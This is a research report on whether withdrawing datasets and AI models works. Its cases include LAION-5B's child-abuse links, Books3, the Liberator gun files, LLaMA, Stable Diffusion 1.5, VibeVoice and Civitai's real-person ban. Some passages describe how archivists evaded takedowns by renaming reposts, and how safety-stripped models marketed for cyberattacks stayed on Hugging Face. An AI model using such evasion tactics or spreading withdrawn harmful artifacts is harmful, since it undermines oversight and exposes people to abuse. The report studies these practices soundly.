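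An AI model did the reading behind the 79% figure, and no person checked this part of its work. In an early test, the method for matching titles got 25 of 30 matches right, which fell short of the standard Gracia had set in advance, but it got 145 of 150 right in a larger test. Errors on this scale would not change the main finding. A bigger limitation is that the figure is for retracted articles, not retracted datasets. If anything, notices probably spread more reliably for articles, which have permanent identifiers and a long-established retraction process.

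Marking retractions in public databases doesn't stop later citations on its own either. Gracia examined 397 articles retracted at least two years earlier and found that later papers had cited 53% of them a year or more after retraction. OpenAlex, a free index of research, correctly marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so the citing authors either did not check it or cited the articles anyway. Some may have had good reason to, such as writing about scientific fraud. Of the 24 citations Gracia could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted results, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

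Another experiment by Gracia suggests how much difference an attached notice could make. It used 59 passages of EU law, each containing an error that the authorities later corrected. Five language models saw the original and corrected wording side by side and had to choose the version that applied. They chose correctly 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. But the label was part of the question, so the experiment can't show what would happen if developers added such labels to training data. The result also may not apply to people, since the Reddit user who knew about the DukeMTMC privacy investigation still wanted the data.

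### Medical data on Kaggle

In one recent case on Kaggle, critics objected to a dataset but its host did not act, and in another the host acted without explaining why. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes how Alexander Gibson and Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology investigated two tables of patient data, one about stroke and one about diabetes. Nobody could say where the data came from. The tables contained thousands of duplicate patients and very few gaps, which is unusual for real medical records. Gibson and Barnett found 124 papers that used the tables, and 86 review articles had cited those papers.

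*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, by Gibson, White and colleagues, is the peer-reviewed version of the study. Its final count was 125 papers, according to the news site ThePrint. Journals had retracted seven of them, or about 6%, by July, according to QUT (2026).

Kaggle said it left both tables online because they did not break its rules. When Gibson and Barnett criticised one paper, an author defended it by listing 25 others that had used the same dataset. In a new preprint in July, researchers justified using the stroke table by saying that more than 100 articles had already done so. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that they took that figure from the study that had exposed the problem.

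The dataset Kaggle did remove was a separate collection of images, supposedly of people who had had a stroke. Many of the pictures actually showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition, and others showed celebrities such as Sylvester Stallone. Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle left it up. He then traced four pictures to a dental journal, which complained about copyright, and by July Kaggle had taken the collection down.

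Kaggle replaced the page with an error message that gave no reason. The company told Retraction Watch that it explains a removal to the person who uploaded the data, but did not answer when asked how it informs users. Someone with a copy therefore could not learn from the page that the images were medically useless or that there had been a copyright complaint.

Retraction Watch found at least two papers from 2026 that used the image collection. They may not show use after withdrawal, because Kaggle did not remove the collection until the middle of that year and the researchers could have downloaded it long before. The stroke and diabetes tables, which account for most of the papers, were never withdrawn. Their use shows how hard it is for criticism alone to stop researchers from relying on a discredited dataset, but it is not evidence about the effect of removing one.

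The tables do provide some evidence on whether research use leads to real-world use, which counts of papers usually don't show. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that doctors had probably used three of the models in clinical practice. Developers had built another 11 into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online.

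## Case reports of datasets and files withdrawn as unlawful or dangerous

Researchers who kept using DukeMTMC after 2019 risked little more than criticism. People who keep abuse images or pirated books may face prosecution or a lawsuit, so we would expect them to comply more readily when a dataset's maker or host withdraws it. Four cases give a rough idea of whether they do.

| Artifact | Time in public | Who sought removal | What came down | What remained | Known later use |
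|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B (links to images) | 2022 to December 2023 | LAION itself, after a Stanford report | LAION's datasets and the derivatives it could reach | Private copies; trained models | Papers up to 2026, several of them using a cleaned version |
| NudeNet (nude images) | June 2019 to 2025 | A Canadian child-protection charity | The abuse images it identified, from one site | Any copies already downloaded | No count |
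| Books3 (pirated books) | 2020 to August 2023 | A Danish anti-piracy group | The main download | Private copies; trained models | No count; one holder kept a copy until about 2025 |
| Liberator (printed-gun files) | A few days in May 2013 | The US State Department | The official download | Copies on file-sharing sites | No count |

### The illegal links in LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the pictures that LAION-5B linked to. His team submitted suspicious links to a Microsoft service that compares pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images, so nobody at Stanford had to view or store the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that is allowed to examine such images, checked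 the matches. According to 404 Media, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

In the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that people had noticed worrying captions and pictures in the dataset before, but nobody had measured the problem, partly because the law bars private individuals from looking for CSAM. He began his own study after someone outside Stanford had raised suspicions and failed to get anyone to act.

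LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, at least 14 months after publishing it. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard about the study from Bloomberg only a day before the study was released, although Thiel's team had been working on it since September. An earlier warning might have prevented some downloads, but it would not have removed the copies people already had.

LAION also withdrew its smaller dataset LAION-400M and every derivative it could reach. It asked everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected links themselves. In its takedown notice, it added that European data-protection law required the immediate deletion of the illegal material. Microsoft had made no such request of MS-Celeb-1M users.

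The dataset's original design offered a weaker form of recall. People who found pictures of themselves could ask the website hosting a picture to delete it. The picture would then be "automatically removed" from the dataset, according to *LAION-5B*, but not from copies people had already saved.

### How LAION cleaned a list that other people already had

Removing the illegal links from the dataset could have made them easier to find. If LAION had republished the dataset without them, anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a directory of abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that he had first expected to solve the problem by finding and removing the links. He then realised that the hosting site's public change history would list every link removed.

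In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a replacement with about 5.5 billion entries that hid the dangerous removals among harmless ones. LAION had found 2,236 links to suspected CSAM, but its filters removed around 65 million entries from the original. A stricter version dropped 176 million entries, including most of the pornography.

LAION could find the links without opening them because it had hashed every picture in early 2023 to stop attackers from replacing the linked pictures with malicious ones. It compared these hashes with more than 16 million from the Canadian charity and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that removes abuse images from the web, and 3,114 from Thiel. The 2,236 matches included the 1,008 that Thiel's study had confirmed. LAION thought most of the rest were probably dead links.

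LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to suspected CSAM, but the bound holds only for unaltered copies of images the partner organisations already knew about. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what his team had found. LAION's wider removal probably covered some of the links that the hashes missed, but nobody can guarantee that it covered them all.

People who wanted to keep their old copies could clean them by deleting every entry absent from Re-LAION, without downloading the pictures again or learning which entries were illegal. This partial recall works on private disks, but only if the holders choose to clean their copies.

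### What researchers did with the old and new versions

When LAION released Re-LAION, it was still urging laboratories that used the old dataset to switch, so it evidently believed that some had not. Published papers show part of what researchers did afterwards.

Some papers used the replacement, Re-LAION. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took 10,000 pictures from it because the takedown had made the original unavailable. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, made a dataset of 19 million captioned pictures from Re-LAION. LAION requires people to state their affiliation and accept terms before they download Re-LAION, whereas Merchant and colleagues describe their dataset as publicly available. *Privacy-Aware Visual Language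 Models* (2024) took a more cautious approach. Its derivative contains only links to Re-LAION's pictures and is available only on request.

Others kept an old copy but cleaned it. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 103.8 million pictures, 46.3 million of them from LAION. The team started with the English part of LAION-5B and removed the 1.29 million pictures missing from the stricter version of Re-LAION. Those pictures could not have come from Re-LAION, so the original list must still have been in use somewhere more than two years after its withdrawal. This is evidence that the recall failed to eliminate copies, but also that at least one team followed LAION's recommendation for using them.

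Researchers also kept using pictures they had downloaded before the withdrawal. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in nearly 376 million pictures, about 91% of the original dataset, to measure how far biases in training data carry over into models. They had collected the pictures in September 2022, 15 months before LAION withdrew the list of links. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the captions and web addresses of a 1.2-billion-image subset of LAION-5B. They found that its quality filter favoured pictures with captions that mentioned women and tended to exclude those with captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. A complete recall would have prevented studies like these as well as the training of new models.

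A fourth response was to use a different dataset. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) appeared a month after the takedown and had already used LAION data. It acknowledges the problem, announces a move to COYO-700M for further work, and expresses confidence that COYO raises no ethical or legal concerns. That confidence seems premature, because COYO also draws on Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages used to build LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues report that DataComp CommonPool, which stayed online, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. The overlap does not prove that CommonPool contains the same illegal links, since its makers applied their own filters, but it does show that much of LAION-5B's content remained available after the takedown.

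Nobody seems to have counted how many papers used the old list, the replacement or neither. Published papers may exaggerate how thoroughly people complied, because researchers have good reason to mention that they cleaned their data and even stronger reason not to mention that they still have abuse images on a server.

### Models trained on LAION-5B

Nine days after publishing his report, Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models", and that he knew of none that had been removed. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on part of LAION-5B, and Thiel estimated that thousands of other models had been built on the generator. His report recommended that hosts stop distributing, where feasible, any of these models that lacked safety measures.

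Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in late August 2024, eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset. By 7 September, a community account there was offering the model again. In November, the child-safety group Thorn wrote in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024) that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to make CSAM in dark-web communities.

A cleaner dataset could not fix models that people had already downloaded, and removing only the illegal links might not have made new models safe. Thorn's case study attributes the risk partly to abuse images in the training data and partly to the combination of explicit pictures of adults with ordinary pictures of children. Re-LAION's stricter version does more to address that combination because it leaves out most of the explicit material.

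The Internet Watch Foundation counted 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Better video generators probably account for much of the increase, so it doesn't measure the effect of withdrawing LAION-5B.

Tracing the models derived from a dataset takes considerable work, even when their developers have published papers about them. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) investigated PLIP, a medical-imaging model whose developers had used 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B. They found four later medical models that relied on PLIP, and the search took more than 60 hours.

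The risk of illegal images in PLIP's own training data was small. A random sample of 32,000 entries would have contained an average of 32,000 × 2,236 ÷ 5.85 billion, or about 0.012, matches. Even if there were really five times as many illegal links, the chance of including one would have been only about 6%, and medical pictures were presumably less likely than average to be illegal. The 60 hours are more worrying, because a developer recalling a seriously dangerous model would need to find its descendants much faster.

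### Six years on a torrent site

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that developers use to train software to recognise nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of them were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. Academic Torrents had listed the collection since June 2019. After the Centre sent a removal notice in 2025, the identified images disappeared from the site.

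The charity does not report whether people kept sharing the torrent, or how many had downloaded the images over the previous six years.

It did find more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used its pictures or used a classifier trained on them. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had relied on the classifier, so most of the use in this sample came through a trained model. Many of the researchers who relied on it may never have downloaded the images, and asking them to delete their copies would have changed little. These works all appeared before the removal, so they are not evidence that anyone defied it. Developers use such classifiers to screen out explicit pictures, so recalling the classifier as well might have weakened some protections against the material that prompted the complaint.

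### Books3 and the researcher's copy

Books3 contains nearly 200,000 books from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated books. It appeared in 2020 and became part of The Pile, a larger collection of text for training language models. In August 2023, the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents authors and publishers, persuaded the website hosting the main copy to take it down. By then, Meta had used parts of Books3 to train Llama 1 and Llama 2, as it admitted in early 2024.

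A court filing from October 2026 is rare evidence of what happened to a private copy of Books3. Van der Sar, in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*, describes the filing, a joint report by Meta and the authors and publishers suing it. According to the plaintiffs, the former Meta researcher Stephen Roller testified that he downloaded Books3 by torrent and knowingly distributed it. They say he did this while working at Meta, and that Meta had copies when he left in January 2023. They also say he deleted his own copy about a year before the filing, possibly after receiving a second subpoena, because of "all this litigation".

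Meta disputes much of this account. It says Roller did not know when he had downloaded The Pile, never testified that he had done so for Meta, and might have wanted it for himself or for another employer. Meta adds that he kept the copy on his personal computer and deleted it more than two years after leaving the company because he didn't need it. In August, Meta had told one of the plaintiffs that it did not believe it had obtained Books3 by torrent.

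By both sides' accounts, Roller kept his copy after the 2023 takedown, and even by Meta's he still had it at least 17 months later. If the plaintiffs are right about his motive, he deleted it because he was personally drawn into a lawsuit, not because of the takedown. One man's disputed testimony is weak evidence about other people with copies, most of whom will never receive a subpoena. Lawsuits can also discourage deletion, since people involved in them normally have to preserve relevant evidence.

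The legal argument against training on the books has also weakened. In 2025, the court ruled that training Llama on books was fair use, which left Meta's torrent downloads as the main open issue in the authors' case. A company that obtains the text lawfully could therefore hope to defend training on it, but no laboratory could make a similar defence for keeping abuse images.

### A government tries to recall a dangerous file

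In May 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a mostly 3D-printed gun. Within days, the US State Department told the group to take the files down while it considered whether publishing them online had broken arms-export rules. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, according to Forbes. Copies were soon available on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site outside the department's control.

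Few withdrawals have happened so quickly or had a more powerful party behind them, but the files spread faster. If the downloads represented 100,000 people, each with an independent 0.01% chance of reposting the files, the expected number of reposters would be ten, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99.99%.

Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015, arguing partly that the restriction violated its right to free speech. In 2016, a federal appeals court refused to let the group publish its files while the case continued. The court's majority reasoned that anything posted in the meantime would stay online more or less permanently, even if the government eventually won. That argument was weak for the Liberator, which was already available elsewhere, but it did apply to files the group had not yet released. The government settled in 2018, agreeing to allow publication, but several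 states sued and a federal judge blocked the agreement.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many people used the Liberator files before or after the withdrawal. Download numbers are a poor substitute, because many people probably downloaded the files out of curiosity or as a political gesture.

### Did stronger reasons bring better compliance?

The people and organisations that controlled the official copies responded quickly to strong legal reasons. LAION acted on the day it learned of Stanford's report, and Defense Distributed removed its files almost as soon as the State Department asked. Kaggle, by contrast, kept a medically worthless collection of stroke pictures online until a journal complained about copyright.

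There is also some evidence that researchers who had private copies of LAION-5B, or were looking for one, complied. Several switched to the Re-LAION replacement or filtered their old data. Nothing comparable is recorded for DukeMTMC, but it had no official cleaned version, so the convenience of Re-LAION may explain the difference as much as the law does.

Offenders show no sign of similar compliance. They were still making CSAM with models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 nearly a year after LAION withdrew the dataset. Stronger reasons for withdrawal therefore seem to have influenced hosts the most, had some effect on researchers with reputations to protect, and had little effect on the people most likely to cause serious harm.

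### What a few cases can establish

A single surviving copy proves that a recall was incomplete, and copies of LAION-5B, Books3 and the Liberator files survived. Nobody has reported finding any of the removed NudeNet images elsewhere, so that recall has not been shown to be incomplete.

Three failures are weak evidence of how often recall fails. Even in a random sample of all withdrawals, three failures out of three would rule out only failure rates below about 37%, at 95% confidence. These cases are far from a random sample because well-known failures attract more attention than quiet successes. Private training data also rarely enters the record. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public, and he suspected that companies' undisclosed datasets had similar problems to varying degrees.

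A more reliable estimate would require a list of everything a large repository withdrew in a given year, compiled before anyone knew which items had resurfaced. Researchers could then search for every item by the same method and report the share they found.

Even that would not measure how much people would have used the artifacts if they had stayed up. For LAION-5B, researchers could compare its use before and after December 2023 with that of COYO-700M, which comes from the same web archive and stayed available. But at least one team moved from LAION to COYO because of the takedown. Each such move would make the fall in LAION's use look larger relative to COYO's.

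## Case reports of withdrawn model weights

Copies of well-known models have resurfaced after withdrawal even faster than copies of the well-known datasets. The dataset MS-Celeb-1M took about two months to reach a torrent site. People reposted the language model WizardLM-2 within hours and the speech generator VibeVoice-Large on the day Microsoft deleted it. Mage-Flow, a family of image generators, had been copied before Microsoft removed it.

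| Model | Time on offer | Copies found | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (language model) | To approved researchers from 24 February 2023; leaked about a week later | A torrent; reposts on GitHub and Hugging Face | GitHub acted against 403 linked projects in March 2023 |
| WizardLM-2 (language model) | A few hours in April 2024 | Reposts on GitHub and Hugging Face; a commercial service | Available in April 2024; no later check |
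| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 2022 to August 2024 | Reposts on Hugging Face; a copy on Civitai; a commercial service | Archive copy on Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| VibeVoice-Large (speech generator) | 26 August to 4 September 2025 | Reposts; compressed and converted versions | Converted version on Hugging Face in August 2026 |
| Mage-Flow (image generators) | 22 July to about 29 July 2026 | Reposts; versions repackaged for other software | A popular image program still linked to a copy in November 2026 |

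### LLaMA and the reach of a copyright notice

LLaMA was a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta offered it to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a torrent of the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. Users soon uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

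One of these requests, Meta (2023), shows that a host can act against hundreds of projects after a single complaint. A company acting for Meta named one GitHub project, llama-dl, and alleged that most of its forks also infringed Meta's rights. A fork is a copy of a project that GitHub records as linked to the original. Because this network of linked projects had more than 100 members, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them, although the company had reviewed only a "representative number". The complaint covered pages that helped people download the model as well as pages that hosted it, so the 403 projects may not all have contained the weights.

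GitHub could act this quickly because it had a record of who had copied from whom. Someone who downloaded the files and uploaded them as a new project would not have been in that record, and GitHub had no control over the torrent. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

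Meta never released LLaMA openly, so the leak is better evidence about gated access than about open release. The access controls failed within about a week. After the leak, the restrictive licence still gave Meta grounds to demand that hosts remove copies. Developers who publish under a permissive licence usually give up that option.

### WizardLM-2, withdrawn within hours

Microsoft researchers deleted WizardLM-2 a few hours after posting it on a popular site because they had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, which evidently made a recall impossible.

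OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, was launching a WizardLM-2 service when Microsoft withdrew the model. OctoAI went ahead with the launch, labelling the service experimental and calling it "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model on which Microsoft had built WizardLM-2. OctoAI explained in its announcement what the model was, but a customer who saw only the name might not have known.

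OctoAI also said that interest surged after the withdrawal, as Reddit users clamoured for a model they presumed was toxic. Such publicity could make a repost more likely, although OctoAI was promoting its own service and gave no figures.

WizardLM-2 may not have been especially toxic. OctoAI had a testing company, Vijil, try 9,900 prompts on it and two Mistral models. WizardLM-2's pass rate averaged 98.3% across nine categories, compared with 89.5% for the Mistral model it was based on. OctoAI's summary lists 92.9% for the other, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but that figure looks like a mistake, because the model's nine listed scores average 98.5%, about the same as WizardLM-2's.

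OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks. Still, if the scores are roughly right, the surviving copies added little toxic output to what people could already get from the base model. The recall failed completely, but this probably caused little of the harm that the missing test was meant to detect.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Long before Runway withdrew its image generator, Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train it, asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Stability AI later reversed the request, according to Hugging Face's *Report : Legal issue(s)* thread.

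Thiel called for hosts to stop offering unsafe versions of Stable Diffusion, in effect a partial recall. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making an old version disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet".

IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that an image generator was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before Runway removed it, more than any other image generator on the site. The model and hundreds of derivatives remained available on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

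Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* listing shows that a community account soon reposted the model. Hugging Face had said it did not remove the original, so the repost did not violate a ban by the host. A developer can withdraw its own page without giving the host a reason to reject copies.

The missing page confused some users. In July 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook an error message for a problem with the licence agreement and asked for access. Someone replied that the page was gone and recommended the community copy, which had the same content.

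DeepInfra, a commercial service, still offered Stable Diffusion v1.5 under its original name in September 2025. An archive copy was on Hugging Face in July 2026. Its uploader, ZXC172, described the model in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as "several major generational upgrades behind", so some people evidently preserve models for the record even when better ones are available.

### VibeVoice and the permissive licence

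VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers and can imitate a voice from a recording. Microsoft published a version with 1.5 billion weights on 25 August 2025 and a larger one, with about 7 billion, the next day. It deleted the larger model and the code on 4 September, according to the maintainer of a backup of the code, who had already saved both.

Microsoft restored the code page the next day without the code. It said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". That condition was almost impossible to meet for a model people could run on their own computers. Microsoft later revised the statement, dropping the condition and saying only that it had removed the code.

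The withdrawal was incomplete even on Microsoft's own pages. In May 2026, Microsoft still linked to the smaller model's weights. A copy of its documentation from September, GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, lists the larger model as disabled and the smaller one as available. Users could combine the official weights with somebody else's copy of the code.

Copies of the larger model came from more than one place. The *vibevoice-models* page on Hugging Face traced its copy to a repost made on 4 September. A different uploader took the files for *VibeVoice 7B*, another Hugging Face page, from ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site that had also offered the model under Microsoft's name. *VibeVoice 7B* argued that Microsoft's MIT licence allows anyone to redistribute the model, and invited rights holders who disagreed to file a copyright complaint.

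The argument seems sound, since the MIT licence permits copying and redistribution. Many other makers are in the same position. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that more than 60% of the licences reported were permissive, chiefly MIT and Apache 2.0. A host can still remove a permissively licensed model under its own rules, but the maker usually can't use copyright to force it to.

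The preserved copy of the withdrawn model became easier to use and adapt even after Microsoft stopped updating it. Volunteers who maintain a public copy of Microsoft's code added tools for fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples) so that users could adapt the model to a new language or voice. By August 2026, someone had converted the larger model to work with Hugging Face's Transformers software, according to Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* page.

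Some of the original safeguards may have survived copying. Microsoft described an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark in the generated speech, and a log of requests kept to detect abuse. The uploader of *vibevoice-models* claimed that all of these were built into the weights. That can't be true of the log, because weights on a user's own computer do not send Microsoft a record of the user's requests.

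In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller speech model with fixed voices and no voice cloning. Like Re-LAION-5B, it gave ordinary users a safer alternative to the withdrawn version, but people who wanted to imitate someone's voice had no reason to switch.

### Mage-Flow

Microsoft released the six Mage-Flow models, which generate and edit images, on 22 July 2026. Its *Mage* page restricts them to research, but the licence is again MIT. By 29 July, a brief Daily News summary, *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, had reported that the official pages no longer worked.

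The best direct evidence comes from *Mage-Flow*, where M-vdBerg, who reposted one of the models, stated that the original was no longer on Hugging Face. M-vdBerg reported downloading the model around 30 July, before the removal, which doesn't quite fit the news summary. The date may be slightly wrong, or Microsoft may have removed the models at different times. Neither source gives a reason for the removal, and Microsoft does not seem to have published one.

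M-vdBerg took more care than most of the people who shared copies of MS-Celeb-1M. The repost includes Microsoft's original description, keeps the research-only restriction and supplies hashes for checking the files. M-vdBerg also offered to remove the copy if a rights holder asked. This kind of uploader might well comply with a recall, but Microsoft would have to ask, and the request would be more likely to succeed if it gave a reason.

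Users of ComfyUI, a program for generating images, could also get the weights from Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* page, which had versions repackaged for the program by 26 July, before the withdrawal. The file list covers four of the six models and seems to leave out the two base versions, so archivists and software developers may save the most useful variants first. In November, ComfyUI's documentation still linked to the repackaged weights and included an option to run Mage-Flow on the company's cloud service, so users might not have noticed that Microsoft had withdrawn the models.

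### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Hosting sites sometimes remove models against the wishes of the people who uploaded them. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. Many of these were small add-on files that make an existing image generator depict a particular person, often a female celebrity. 404 Media had reported that people used them to make nonconsensual sexual images.

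Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich. It had given uploaders brief notice. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and shared software that could move models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models there.

The archivists gave the reposts generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The ban therefore made the models harder for casual users to discover, but anyone who knew about a separate index website could easily look up a model there by its old name, link or hash.

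Wagner and Cetinic's list is unusually valuable because it includes deleted models whether or not anyone reposted them. Comparing the two totals suggests that about one in ten had reappeared in this archive. The share eventually reposted could be higher, since the archive was still growing and people could have posted copies elsewhere. Even so, most of the deleted models had not appeared in the archive within about two months, despite advance notice and an organised effort to save them.

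The simple model of reposting assumes that uploaders act independently, so a one-in-ten chance of reappearance corresponds to an average of about 0.1 reposters per model. But these uploaders did not act independently. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection. Whether a model survived probably depended largely on whether one of these uploaders had saved it. They may also have started with the most popular models, in which case the surviving tenth could account for far more than a tenth of the use.

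This concentration meant Hugging Face could remove many copies by acting against a few accounts. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of models in July 2025, the company removed only some of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Transformer then found many more models from the same accounts.

Hugging Face's policy was part of the difficulty. It prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media noted that it had no explicit rule against models of real people. A model of a politician, for example, might be used for satire. Because the files had generic names and no descriptions, a moderator would have to investigate the purpose of each one, whereas Civitai could enforce its ban on models of real people by looking at what a model depicted.

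### One cyberattack model removed, others left

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that had its safety restrictions removed and that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered similar models, including one updated in the previous few days. Other publishers also had models on the site that they advertised for offensive use.

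In July, Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models that their publishers labelled as having their restrictions removed. Most may have complied with the site's rules, which forbid models designed for purposes such as gaining unauthorised access but don't forbid a model merely for answering any request. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one model marketed for attacks and not the others.

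Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that this was different from distributing ready-made versions to everyone. If he is right, a consistent policy could reduce misuse by less skilled people, even if it did little to stop experts. Removing one model could hardly have that effect while close substitutes remained on the same site, since its users could switch to those without needing a repost.

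### Why a withdrawn model's descendants matter

Withdrawing a model does not withdraw the models that other people have made from it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) traced these relationships on Hugging Face. For half of the models with at least one recorded descendant, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own, often by a large margin. In those cases, a recall of only the original would miss more than half of the family's downloads.

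Many derived models are close substitutes for their parents. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were compressed versions, which use less memory and do much the same job. If IBM withdrew Granite 3.1, most users could use one of those instead.

The terms of use also change as models pass from one developer to another. Laufer and colleagues found that licences generally become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the earlier model's terms. The same happened with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

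Tracing descendants should be easier for image models than for language models. Horwitz and colleagues analysed more than 314,000 models and found that over 96% of the computer-vision models were one step from the root of their family, compared with 55% of the language models. More than 5% of the language models were at least five steps away. Developers also merge language models much more often, so a descendant can have several parents, and removing it because of one would also remove work based on the others. For either type, a host can follow only the links it knows about, and most models on the site don't name a parent.

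Horwitz and colleagues point to a method that recovers a model's earlier weights from fine-tuned versions of it. The method might not work for every model family, but it means that deleting all direct copies would not guarantee the model was gone.

Some descendants do depend on the original. An add-on doesn't work without the image generator it modifies, so newcomers who want to use one made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 must find a copy of that model. The atlas recorded 3,038 references to Runway's deleted page. These broken links must have inconvenienced some people, but they also gave people working on thousands of projects a reason to want a replacement copy, which the community account soon supplied.

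### Whether use fell

Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these withdrawals reduced use compared with what would have happened otherwise. Download counts give some clues but are difficult to compare.

In November 2025, the download counter on the main community copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed 2.36 million. The listing doesn't give a period, but Hugging Face's counters normally cover about a month. If this one did, monthly downloads were about 61% lower than the 6 million that IEEE Spectrum reported for the month before the withdrawal.

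Several things other than the withdrawal could explain the difference. Newer image generators had appeared in the intervening 15 months, and the counter covers only one copy of the model. Some of the original downloads probably came from software that fetched the model automatically from a fixed address. Those downloads would have stopped when the page disappeared, even if the software's users already had the model or later changed the address. A better study would add up downloads across all the copies that can be found and compare the trend with that of image generators of a similar age that stayed online.

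The same counter is much stronger evidence that heavy use continued. If it counted monthly downloads, a single unofficial copy was still getting more than 2 million a month over a year after the withdrawal. Thorn's case study of dark-web communities indicated that harmful use continued too.

Copies of the other models were downloaded much less. Sarracino (2025), *VibeVoice-Large-Q8*, a compressed version of VibeVoice-Large, had 2,712 downloads in one month, around December 2025. One copy of a repost of Microsoft's model had three downloads in a month the following summer, and OsGo's copy of *Mage-Flow* had seven in a month. The sum of such figures would not be total use, because Hugging Face did not track downloads of M-vdBerg's copy and showed no figure for the converted VibeVoice model.

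The differences between copies could still matter to a host. If most people use one or two well-known copies, removing those would inconvenience many more users than removing dozens of obscure ones. Those users would probably look for another copy, but some might give up or choose a different model.

### Withdrawals that nobody noticed

The five models in the table, like the famous dataset cases, are a poor guide to how often withdrawn artifacts resurface, because they all came from prominent companies and the reposts helped make the withdrawals newsworthy.

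Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models from which others had been made, and 1,612 of those (almost 5%) were no longer on Hugging Face. Very few of these deletions could have received press coverage. The total number of unreported deletions is probably much larger, since a deleted model with no surviving descendants would be unlikely to appear in their data.

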